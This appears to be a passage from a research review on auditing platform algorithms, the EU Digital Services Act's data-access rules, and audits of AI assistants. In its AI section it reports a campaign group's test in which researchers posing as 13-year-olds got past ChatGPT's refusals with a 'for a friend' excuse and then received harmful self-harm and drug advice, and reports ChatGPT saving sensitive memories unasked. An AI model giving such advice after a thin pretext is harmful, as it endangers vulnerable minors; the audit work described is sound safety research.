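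As in the X experiments, the comparison therefore leaves out any effect of ranking on what people post. Milli and colleagues make this point about Guess and colleagues' null result. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomised trials suit outcomes that arise separately in each person but are a poor way to find the causes of polarisation across a society.

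Cunningham tries to estimate the difference. Real social media use lasts years instead of weeks, involves friends and family as well as the user, and includes other platforms. Allowing for such differences, he guesses that the total effect is 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure. An effect just under the limit of 0.03 could then mean a total of 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, compared with growth of 1.1 over the past 40 years. Cunningham also says the results are consistent with social media having caused all of that growth, which seems to go beyond what his own numbers support.

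He still doubts that social media caused most of the polarisation, for reasons unrelated to the experiments. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access, and other countries haven't seen a similar rise.

Meta, unlike outsiders, could have tested part of the social effect by giving whole clusters of friends the same feed. The effects of years of use before the experiment are harder to test, and Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture them. They looked for different effects among people who had joined Facebook more recently and found none, but even the newest of these users had already used Facebook before the experiment.

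### Independence by permission

The project appointed an observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who sat in on about 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In "Independence by permission", published in *Science*, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but concluded that the project should not serve as a model.

In an interview published in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), Wagner explains why the academic team never held the raw data. Academics who work with platforms often get raw data by becoming temporary employees, but this team refused to be paid so that nobody could say Meta had bought the results. Its members could ask Meta's researchers to run an analysis and watch on a shared screen.

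Some of the researchers wanted to invent new features that might reduce polarisation or help people tell true claims from false ones, but Meta only allowed experiments that switched off or reordered what was already on its platforms, not ones that required new engineering. The results are therefore little evidence of how much better a feed could be.

The academics also had to know what to ask for. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that network data would have been possible, and another team turned out to be using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

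The order of publication also helped Meta. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and had told Wagner that these papers were the least likely to find large effects. There were innocent reasons to agree, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. But the first headlines were mostly about Facebook not being to blame, and a broader study of what circulated on the platform was left until later.

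Later papers also depended on Meta. Allcott and colleagues had planned to keep political adverts out of people's feeds until December 2020, but had to end the experiment on election day because Meta unexpectedly stopped running such adverts for everyone. Appel and colleagues found that deceptive networks, groups of accounts that hide who runs them, reached at least 37 million Facebook users, or 15% of active American adults on the platform. Three of the 49 networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached. Meta had identified all 49, so the study leaves out any networks the company missed. A person could also count as reached after barely seeing a post, because Facebook counts a view once a post has been on the screen for a quarter of a second.

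Wagner wants researchers to have access to raw data and company employees to have legal protection when they share what they know. Researchers would then have a right to the data and wouldn't depend on a company's permission. The DSA tries to establish such a right in the EU. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, notes that platforms rarely collaborate on such experiments. It introduces an article that Tucker co-wrote for *Science* about the study that re-ranked X's feed without the company's help.

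## The Digital Services Act: a legal right to platform data

In the 2020 election project, academics could use only the data that Meta agreed to provide. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a regulator can order a company to give researchers access to its internal records. The researchers must first pass a demanding check, and their research must concern one of the harms listed in the law.

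The DSA became law in 2022, but the detailed rules on internal data took effect only on 29 October 2025. In the meantime, Twitter ended academics' free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). One reason for such restrictions, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), is that platforms want to stop rival AI companies training on their data without permission.

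The right applies only to very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These include Facebook, TikTok and Google Search, and the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

### Public and non-public data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to platform data. The first, Article 40(12), covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company, which must give them access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. They have to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and show that they need the data. They don't have to work for a research organisation, so campaign groups can also apply.

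Public data can show what people post and how popular it is, but not which posts appeared in a particular person's feed. For that, researchers need non-public data, which Article 40(4) makes available to "vetted researchers". They may use it only to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures companies take against them. The DSA's list of systemic risks includes the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and mental well-being. A study of whether TikTok makes teenagers more depressed would fit this list, but a study of whether it changes their taste in music probably wouldn't, even though the methods might be identical.

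### From application to data

The procedure is set out in Article 40 and in a supplementary law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act. Researchers apply through an online portal run by the Commission. They have to show that they

- belong to a research organisation,
- are independent of commercial interests,
- have disclosed who funds the project,
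- can keep the data secure and confidential,
- need the data, for the period they request, to answer their question,
- will use the data only to study systemic risks or measures against them, and
- will publish the results free of charge.

Researchers who want personal data also need a legal basis for using it under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The public interest can serve as that basis, so researchers don't have to ask every user for consent. This is a major advantage over data donation, in which most people who join a survey never supply a usable file. But researchers must show that they have assessed the risks to the people whose data they would see.

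Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers can apply to the one in their own country, which gives an initial opinion, but the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the decision. For most of the large platforms, this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. If the deciding regulator approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which specifies the data, the dates on which access must begin and end, and the security conditions.

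The company can then ask the regulator to change the request, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that providing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the researchers' needs. Under the delegated act, commercial interests may justify stricter security, but not an automatic refusal.

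| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Regulator | 80 working days, or longer in justified cases |
| Ask for changes to the request | Company | 15 days |
| Rule on the proposed changes | Regulator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and begin | Regulator and company | 20 working days |
| Complete the mediation | Regulator and company | 40 working days |

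If every step takes the maximum time and the regulator grants no extension, the process lasts 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or seven to eight months. The regulator can shorten this by declining to take part in mediation. The company pays for the mediator, who can't overrule the regulator. Either side can still go to court.

The regulator also decides how researchers get the data. The company may send them a copy, or they may have to work in a secure processing environment, a protected computer system where they can analyse the data but not take them away. The company has to provide the documentation researchers need to understand the data, and it can't stop them using standard analysis software unless the reasoned request says otherwise. On paper, these rules give researchers much more freedom than the academics in the 2020 project had.

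### Records that could show influence

The delegated act's examples of data that researchers can request include records of what individual users saw and did, the data a company uses to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests on new features. These examples appear in a recital, a part of an EU law that guides its interpretation but creates no duties of its own.

Exposure records for all users would solve several problems that outsiders face, because they would cover phones as well as desktop computers and include people who would never volunteer for a study. But even a complete record of what everyone saw would not show how users would have behaved under a different algorithm.

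Records of when the ranking changed can help if a company introduced a new version in some places before others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform updates its algorithm in Ireland in March and in Denmark in June. Between February and April, the average Irish teenager goes from 10 dieting videos a week to 16, and the average Danish teenager goes from 10 to 12. The estimated effect of the update on exposure is

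(16 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 4 videos a week

The Danish figure is an estimate of what would have happened in Ireland without the update. The estimate is valid only if the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend. A fashion for dieting in Ireland alone, for example, would make it unreliable. Researchers would also need the exact dates of the update. The delegated act requires companies to supply changelogs (lists of changes to a system) when researchers need them to understand the data.

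Results from an A/B test are better evidence, because the company has already randomised its users. Researchers could also use them to answer questions that the company didn't investigate. For example, a platform might have tested a new ranking formula just to see whether people watched for longer. If researchers obtained the list of who was in each group and everyone's exposure records, rather than only a summary of watch time, they could calculate whether the formula also showed teenagers more videos about self-harm.

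Researchers can't use Article 40(4) to make a platform run a new experiment, such as testing its feed against a chronological one. The article entitles them to "access to data", and the delegated act accepts that a company may be unable to provide data because they don't exist. Article 40(3) lets regulators require a company to explain how it designs and tests its algorithms, but not to run a new test.

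Article 38 of the DSA also makes it easier for outsiders to run their own experiments. It requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to the profiled or unprofiled feed, much as Gauthier and colleagues did with the two feeds on X.

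The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) say that platforms shouldn't steer people towards the profiled feed, and should stop collecting data to profile a user while the unprofiled feed is on. This would complicate an experiment in which people switch back to the profiled feed, because it would have out-of-date information about them and might need time to adjust.

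Platform records also contain little information about what people think or feel. To study effects on opinions or mental health, researchers would need to combine these records with surveys. The delegated act encourages combining data from different sources, but researchers would have to find a way to match each participant's answers to the company's records without exposing anyone's identity.

The law doesn't define "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that companies take advantage of this by interpreting the word narrowly to mean anonymous totals and ready-made datasets. Such totals could hide the people who matter most. In Chen and colleagues' YouTube panel, for example, an average across all users would have made extremist viewing look negligible.

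Researchers also have to describe records they have never seen. Companies must publish catalogues of their data to help with this, and researchers can request data that aren't listed. But Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called the catalogues underdeveloped and superficial in a lecture reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

### The first applications

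Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe how their application, one of the first, failed. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities wanted to study paid political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election, a topic that fits the DSA's category of risks to elections. They requested public posts that were hard to get through TikTok's own research tool, and non-public records such as reports of objectionable videos and internal moderation guidelines.

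The team applied to the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the application because it failed five of the seven conditions. The team hadn't proved that its members worked at universities, because the documents weren't in one of the Irish regulator's official languages. It had also given too little detail about its independence, data security, need for the data and publication plans.

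Goanta and Iamnitchi had expected something like a grant application, but the process was a legal procedure under Irish law. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start. The Irish regulator's guidance for applicants came too late to help them. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported its publication the day after the rejection.

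The strict checks are justified because these records could reveal people's politics, health or sexuality. But the checks favour large universities that can afford the necessary staff, and they slow research on algorithms that may change every few weeks.

By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms. Weller said in her September lecture that regulators go through several rounds of questions with applicants and had not yet approved any application under Article 40(4).

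AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research group based in Berlin, submitted one of the earliest applications in the week the rules took effect. It concerned the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the group says it asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary. It argues that the summaries deprive news sites of visitors and so threaten media pluralism, one of the fundamental rights that the DSA protects.

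AlgorithmWatch sent the application to the German regulator, but the Irish regulator decides on it because Google has its EU base in Dublin. The group had made an earlier request, about chatbots and the European Parliament elections, on 17 February 2024. The access rules were originally due to apply that day, but the delegated act took another 20 months.

If Weller's account is right, AlgorithmWatch had applied for Google's data by mid-September 2026 but had not received it. Any later success should be easy to confirm, because the regulator must publish an overview of every reasoned request on the portal.

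The figures AlgorithmWatch asked for could cover every search in the EU, including those on phones. But comparing searches with and without summaries would have the same weakness as Pew's panel study, because Google chooses which searches get a summary. To measure the effect on clicks, researchers would need the results of a test in which Google withheld summaries from some users at random. If Google ran such a test in the EU, the delegated act supports a request for the results.

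### Enforcement over public data

The Commission has enforced the right to public data more quickly. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. *The DSA Two Years On and What to Expect*, a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, lists three reasons: the deceptive design of X's blue checkmark, a lack of transparency in its advert archive, and its failure to give researchers access to public data. The Commission objected, for instance, that X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from using software to collect public posts (scraping). X has challenged the fine in the EU's General Court.

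In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta's and TikTok's procedures for requesting public data were too burdensome and often left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. Meta denied breaking the law and said it had changed its data access tools to comply with the DSA. TikTok said it had shared data with almost 1,000 research teams, and that demands to relax its safeguards put the DSA in direct tension with the GDPR.

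TikTok's argument is weaker for non-public data. The delegated act states that Article 40(4) creates a legal obligation to share personal data when a regulator requests them, and a legal obligation is a valid reason to share such data under the GDPR. The delegated act doesn't cover public data, so the law is clearer about sharing the more sensitive non-public records than about sharing public posts.

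When the European Commission summarised its enforcement of access to public data in May 2026, it mentioned the fine on X and binding commitments from the online marketplace AliExpress, but no final decision against Meta or TikTok. The outcome of the Meta and TikTok cases matters to audits of influence, even though public data can't show influence by themselves. Researchers who collect donated TikTok histories, for example, need the videos' public pages to find out what the donors watched.

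AlgorithmWatch has also tested how much data companies will treat as public. According to its press release, in October 2025 the group, the Mozilla Foundation and the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory asked six large platforms for regular lists of their most-viewed content in each EU country. More than 20 research organisations would have shared the data. The lists would show which content reached the most people, but not whether the algorithm or the content itself was responsible. Weller said that companies and researchers still disagree about which data count as public.

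### TikTok's feed and the duty to assess risk

The DSA also requires very large platforms and search engines to investigate their own services. Under Article 34, they must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks, including those created by their algorithms. They must do this at least once a year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Under Article 35, they must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

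On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached both duties. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of a type of content as a user interacts with it more. The Commission says that endless, repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image can harm mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults. It also objects that TikTok treats repeated viewing of weight-loss videos as a positive sign of interest, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which quotes the press release.

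*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that Commission officials called it EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender system. They acknowledged that TikTok had identified some of the risks itself, but said it had failed to analyse them properly or introduce suitable safeguards. TikTok disputes the findings. It can examine the Commission's evidence and respond before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

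The DSA covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, so a company can break the law by failing to examine a plausible danger that later turns out to be small. The Commission therefore doesn't have to find that TikTok's feed made a measured number of people depressed, and it has not done so. A company could also comply with the law by assessing a risk carefully and taking every reasonable precaution, and still have a feed that harms some of its users.

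This standard suits regulators, who would otherwise have to wait years for conclusive evidence while children used the service. But even a final decision against TikTok would establish only that the company had failed in its legal duties, not how much its feed changes people's mood.

Outside audits support part of the Commission's description. In the tests with Le and colleagues' program and the cloned TikTok accounts, engaging with a topic led to more videos on it, but neither test measured harm to people.

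The duty to take effective measures comes closer to requiring platforms to measure an effect. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, meant to avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that break no rules but may cause problems when viewed repeatedly. The assessment doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok allows and gives little information about what people see after a first video of this kind.

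TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium, partly because of how many videos it removes for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion applies to videos that TikTok permits, so figures on removals can't show whether dispersion works. TikTok also reports how many people use its optional controls, but that doesn't show what effect the controls have.

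Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people switch on a control designed to reduce sad videos. They then see an average of nine a day, but might have seen 12 without it, because they probably had the saddest feeds to begin with. In that case, the effect is 9 − 12 = −3 videos a day. Comparing them with everyone else, who sees six, would give 9 − 6 = +3 and wrongly suggest that the control increases sad videos. The number of people who switched it on doesn't show whether it reduced sad videos.

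TikTok could measure how dispersion affects what users see by giving a random group a stronger version and comparing how often they and other users get a run of similar videos. To learn whether dispersion also improves mental health, TikTok would have to survey both groups. Vetted researchers could request the results of such tests if TikTok has run them.

The Commission had already used the same legal approach in February 2026. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it said that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how features such as autoplay, infinite scroll and personalised recommendations could harm its users.

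### The yearly compliance audits

Very large platforms and search engines must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Under Article 37, the auditor checks whether the company has met its DSA obligations, including risk assessment, and any commitments it has made under the EU's codes of conduct. The auditor can access the company's data and premises, and must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

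If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends improvements, and the company has a month to set out what it will do or explain why it won't act. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but can remove confidential information.

These audits could reveal that a company has no proper test of its safeguards. The auditor doesn't have to run an experiment on users, so a positive opinion doesn't mean that an algorithm has little influence on them. The auditor must not have a conflict of interest, but the company pays for the audit, which gives auditors who want repeat business a reason to avoid harsh conclusions.

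### Proposals in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States have considered similar rights. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to create a data access system for online safety researchers, but ministers have to write regulations before anyone can use it. According to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026), an expert group set up by a UK research programme still found significant barriers in September 2026. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, argues that researchers need such data to find out whether new protections for teenagers work. In the US, the best-known proposal is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a 2023 Senate bill that would have required platforms to share data with university researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved. It would also have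 legally protected researchers and journalists who used research accounts or data donated through browser extensions, provided they took steps to protect privacy. The DSA's Article 40 gives researchers a route to companies' data but contains no such explicit protection for sock puppets and browser panels, on which most of the evidence about these platforms still depends.

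## AI assistants: scripted users and donated conversations

In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA, whose rules were written mainly for feeds, shops and search engines. Outside researchers had already begun to audit AI assistants with scripted users and donated records, as they had with YouTube and TikTok. Both methods need changes because an assistant writes its own answers instead of choosing from items that other people made.

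### No list of items to count

An auditor of YouTube can score each video once and then count how often each kind appears, but an AI assistant composes every answer anew, partly at random. The same question can get a refusal one time and detailed instructions five minutes later, so a single conversation shows only that an answer is possible. An auditor has to ask the question many times to estimate how common that answer is.

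Auditors then have to judge the answers. Researchers who study feeds can use existing lists of partisan or extremist channels, but no such list exists for newly generated answers. Most teams have a language model score the answers and check a sample by hand, so the scoring model's mistakes end up in the results.

The user also shapes the answer. Unlike TikTok, which receives swipes and likes, an assistant receives sentences that may reveal the user's age, mood and opinions, as well as the answer they hope for. A second question usually depends on the first reply, so a fixed script can soon stop making sense. Some assistants also carry over information from earlier sessions, which a new test account doesn't have, so two people who type the same words may get different answers.

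Choosing a comparison is also harder for assistants than for feeds. Auditors of feeds often use the chronological feed as the baseline, but assistants have no equivalent. Without ChatGPT's advice, someone might have searched Google, asked a friend or done nothing, and the assistant's effect would be different in each case.

### Posing as a teenager

In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a test in which its researchers posed as three 13-year-olds. One persona talked to ChatGPT about self-harm and suicide, one about eating disorders and one about substance abuse, each using 20 prepared prompts (Vilcarino, *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*, 2025). According to the summary in CommBox's *Fake friend*, the researchers easily got round refusals by saying the question was for a friend or a presentation.

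CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) says that one persona received advice on self-harm within two minutes. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and reported that ChatGPT typically gave a warning but then provided a detailed, personalised plan (PBS, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, 2025).

The researchers also sent prompts on the same themes repeatedly to the underlying model and judged 638 of its 1,200 responses (53%) harmful. If the responses were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. But if they came from the same 60 prompts, and each prompt nearly always got the same kind of answer, the effective sample size would be closer to 60 and the margin closer to 13 points.

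More importantly, the campaigners wrote the prompts to probe ChatGPT's weak spots, so the 53% isn't an estimate of how often real teenagers get harmful answers. It also doesn't show whether ChatGPT treated children differently from adults, which would require sending the same prompts while posing as a 30-year-old. The test is still good evidence that a child could have got past the safeguards with a simple excuse. Shortly before the test came out, OpenAI had announced changes to ChatGPT, including reminders to take breaks. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), these changes were a response to wider criticism of how ChatGPT handles users in emotional distress.

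*SAFE-Teen* (2026) compares chatbots' replies with and without an added instruction to take account of teenage users. It expands 106 scenarios, including suicide risk, unsafe medical advice and unhealthy reliance on the chatbot, into 983 versions. Eighteen models produced 32,555 simulated conversations, about half of them with the instruction. The instruction included avoiding romantic roleplay and directing a teenager in immediate danger to emergency help. Both halves use the same scenarios, so any consistent difference between the replies is an effect of the instruction. This shows what a company could achieve by adding such an instruction, whether or not its own product already contains something similar.

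Some risks are hard to score because the request itself is harmless. In one test prompt from *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child-safety experts judge chatbots, a 14-year-old asks what to buy for a boyfriend's 33rd birthday. A list of banned topics wouldn't catch this, and a helpful list of presents would be a bad answer.

Auditors can replace a fixed script with a second language model that plays the user. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) gives this model a profile that combines a mental-health vulnerability with an aim, and lets it talk to one of nine chatbots for up to ten turns. The auditor can then change either the vulnerability or the aim, keep the other the same, and see how the chatbot's replies change.

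A simulated user can also appear to change its mind. For example, a model playing a lonely teenager might write, "You're right, I'll stop talking to my parents." That reply shows only what a language model writes in that role, and the model may give in much sooner or later than a teenager would. An auditor can use the conversation as evidence of what the chatbot says to such a user, but not of how people respond.

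### The app and the developer interface

Most large tests, including the 1,200-response part of CCDH's study, use the application programming interface (API), which makes thousands of trials practical by letting software send text directly to a model. To test the consumer app, researchers often have to paste in each question and copy out the answer by hand.

But the app adds things that the API leaves out. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health questions, lists the company's own instructions to the model and memories of earlier chats. Researchers can add similar settings to the API but can't fully recreate the app, because the company doesn't publish all of its settings. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) adds that apps may have moderation filters.

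These differences affect results. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites earlier work in which ChatGPT and Gemini, in real users' sessions, answered the same prompts differently from the bare models. *Challenges of Auditing* cites other studies that found ChatGPT and the API differed in the sources they used and in how they handled conspiratorial conversations.

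*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models through both the app and the API, and the answers through the API showed less hostility. A questionnaire designed for people is a strange way to assess software, but the result is a reason not to assume which way an API test errs, for example that it shows the worst case because the app is more cautious. A team with a small budget could run a few hundred of its prompts through the app as well and check whether the rates match.

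### Three hundred ChatGPT histories

Under the GDPR's right of access, people can obtain their ChatGPT conversations much as they can obtain their TikTok viewing history. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected such files from 300 people. (Karnam also led the study that checked TikTok's and Instagram's files against a bot's activity.)

The team recruited people through Prolific and accepted only those with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. About half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. Each person received $2 for a survey and $5 for their conversations, plus up to $5 for optional extras such as uploaded files. The team didn't collect the file containing names and contact details. The 138,000 donated conversations date from December 2022 to January 2026 and contain 825,000 turns, each made up of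 a user's message and ChatGPT's reply.

Researchers previously relied on collections such as WildChat, whose users chat through a third-party site and know that it will share what they write. Most of these users appear only once. The people who donated their conversations to Karnam and colleagues wrote nearly all their messages before they heard of the study, so they can't have written those messages with the study in mind.

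GPT-4o labelled the conversations by topic, any personal data they contained, and whether the user was treating ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion. It also recorded when ChatGPT ended a reply with a question or suggestion and whether the user went along with it. The table shows the main changes, many of which came after GPT-4o was introduced to ChatGPT in May 2024.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
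|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's messages that contained human-like language, such as "I am glad" | about 30% | about 60% |
| Participants who used ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month | about 40% | nearly 70% |
| Average share of a participant's turns that did so | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| Participants who disclosed personal data | 60–70% | over 90% |
| Conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion | about 11% | almost 50% |

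The measures that count people or conversations with "at least one" case exaggerate the change if use is growing. If 5.7% of each person's turns are companion-like and turns are independent, someone with 9 turns a month has a 41% chance of at least one companion-like turn and someone with 20 has a 69% chance, although neither has become more attached to ChatGPT. The share of all turns that are companion-like avoids this problem, and its rise from 5.7% to 9.1% is much smaller in absolute terms.

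Across the whole dataset, users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of turns and ignored one in 24.6%, so they accepted about 43% of those they received. But the number they follow will rise if ChatGPT makes more suggestions, even if users are no more inclined to accept them. The definition of successful steering is also broad enough to include a user answering when ChatGPT asks which medicine they are taking.

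In a check of only 50 conversations, GPT-4o's labels matched human annotators' labels about 77% of the time on average. The annotators also often disagreed with one another. Errors of this size make the levels uncertain, but they would distort the trends only if GPT-4o made different mistakes on older conversations than on newer ones.

### Whether the assistant changed or the user did

Conversations on GPT-4o were 33% more likely to be about health and 52% less likely to be about programming than those on GPT-3.5. The newer model may have drawn people into more personal topics, but people's lives also changed over those three years. Some will have fallen ill, and others will have finished a degree that required programming.

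Suppose, with invented numbers, that a participant asked ChatGPT 2 health questions a month in 2023 and 10 a month in 2025, after a diabetes diagnosis. Suppose also that they would have asked 8 a month in 2025 with the old version of ChatGPT. The log shows an increase of 8 questions a month, but the new version caused only 2 of those (10 − 8). Researchers can't calculate that effect from the log alone, because it doesn't record how many questions the participant would have asked with the old version.

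The averages also cover different people over time. Only early adopters have conversations from the start of 2023, and they may have been unusually interested in programming. As others joined, the average could have moved towards health even if no individual's habits changed.

Users and assistants also influence each other within a conversation. Users disclosed personal data in 26% of turns when ChatGPT used human-like language and in 20% when it didn't. A warm reply may encourage people to disclose more, but ChatGPT is also more likely to reply warmly to someone who writes about a bereavement.

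The rise in human-like language is the clearest sign that the assistant itself changed. Users' own messages showed no such trend, and the rate was similar across topics, so the shift towards health and mental health can't explain much of the rise. The histories show that users were exposed to more human-like language, but not how it affected them.

Larger collections have the same limits. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) studied 84,000 conversations about health and finance from a paid panel of US users of ChatGPT and Gemini. It treated repeated questions and requests for clarification as signs that an answer had been hard to follow. In short answers, a more varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated questions, but this advantage shrank as answers got longer. A difficult question can produce both a long answer and a repeated question, so the length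 may not cause the repetition. These signs also miss users who misunderstand an answer without realising it.

### What ChatGPT stores about its users

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the memories that ChatGPT had saved about 80 of the 300 donors. A memory is a short note that ChatGPT can use in later conversations, for instance that the user is preparing for a job interview. The donated files record when ChatGPT saves one. The team found 2,050 memories from 65 people.

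Only 84 of them (4%) followed a message containing a phrase such as "remember" or "note that". Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT created the other 96% without the user asking. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the search terms they list are English and two-thirds of the participants lived outside the United States.

About 28% of the memories contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% (about 143 of 2,050) contained the kinds it protects most strictly, such as data about health or religion. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive information unless the user asks. Even if all 84 requests had concerned sensitive matters, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 such memories without a detected request. The count depends on GPT-4o's labels, which matched those of human annotators on personal data only 74% of the time.

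Just over half of the memories described the user's state of mind, most often a wish or goal. One recorded that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

The memories were mostly accurate. Dash and colleagues report that 84% were grounded directly in what users had written, but this is weak evidence. The figure is based on how many of a memory's words appear anywhere in the person's history, including earlier memories, and most common words will appear in a long history. In a better test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or closely paraphrased by the user, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as having little or no support. For example, when someone asked for bands like Nirvana, the assistant saved the memory "User likes Nirvana."

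Donated memories could make scripted tests more realistic. With a donor's permission, researchers could load the same memories into several test accounts, leave other accounts empty, and ask them all the same questions. Comparing the answers would show how the memories affect what ChatGPT says.

### Who donates intimate chats

People use some chatbots mainly for company. On Character.AI, users talk to bots that play characters, such as a fictional hero, a therapist or a romantic partner. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users in the United States, of whom 237 also donated chats for $20. The donated chats contained 4,664 sessions and nearly 465,000 messages.

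Only 12% of survey respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using the bots, but 51% described their relationship with the bots in words such as "friend" or "partner". Among donors, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. The donated chats therefore showed a use that a multiple-choice question mostly did not capture, although romantic roleplay can be storytelling rather than a sign of attachment.

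People who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than other users with similar traits and intensity of use. The gap was wider among those who used the bots more intensively or confided in them more. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from a single survey whether the bots make people unhappy or whether people who are already unhappy turn to them.

Participants were more likely to donate their chats if they were single, had used Character.AI for longer or confided more in its bots, and less likely if they had higher well-being or used the bots more intensively. The odds of donating were about 43% lower for each additional point on the intensity score. (A sentence in the paper's supplement says that donors used the bots more intensively, but the table of estimates and its caption both show the opposite.) Donated chats may therefore show more distress than is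 typical and leave out many of the heaviest users, who are among those researchers most want to study.

The team tried to correct for this with a Heckman model, which estimates who is likely to donate and adjusts the results. But the equation that predicts donation uses only time on the platform, gender, age and relationship status. It leaves out well-being, intensity and willingness to confide, so the adjustment relies on statistical assumptions to account for them. Donors also decided which chats to share and could delete passages first, and no such model can recover the messages they held back.

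### Advice, questions and agreement

Donated chats also show how chatbots treat people who really are distressed. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation from two earlier studies. In one, users donated chats with the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. In the other, 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions and ran on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

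A language model sorted users' messages into five types, such as inner distress, requests for help and statements of belief. It sorted the chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice, follow-up questions, warmth and agreement. The researchers then estimated

π(a | s) = probability of reply type a after message type s

The simplest way to do this is to count, but Chu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning. This method searches for rewards that would lead a reward-seeking system to reply as the chatbot did, given what users tend to write next, and then calculates the probabilities from those rewards. The rewards are a mathematical device and don't show what a company trained its system to do. Overall, the method predicted new conversations about as well as smoothed counts, but did better on rare types of message.

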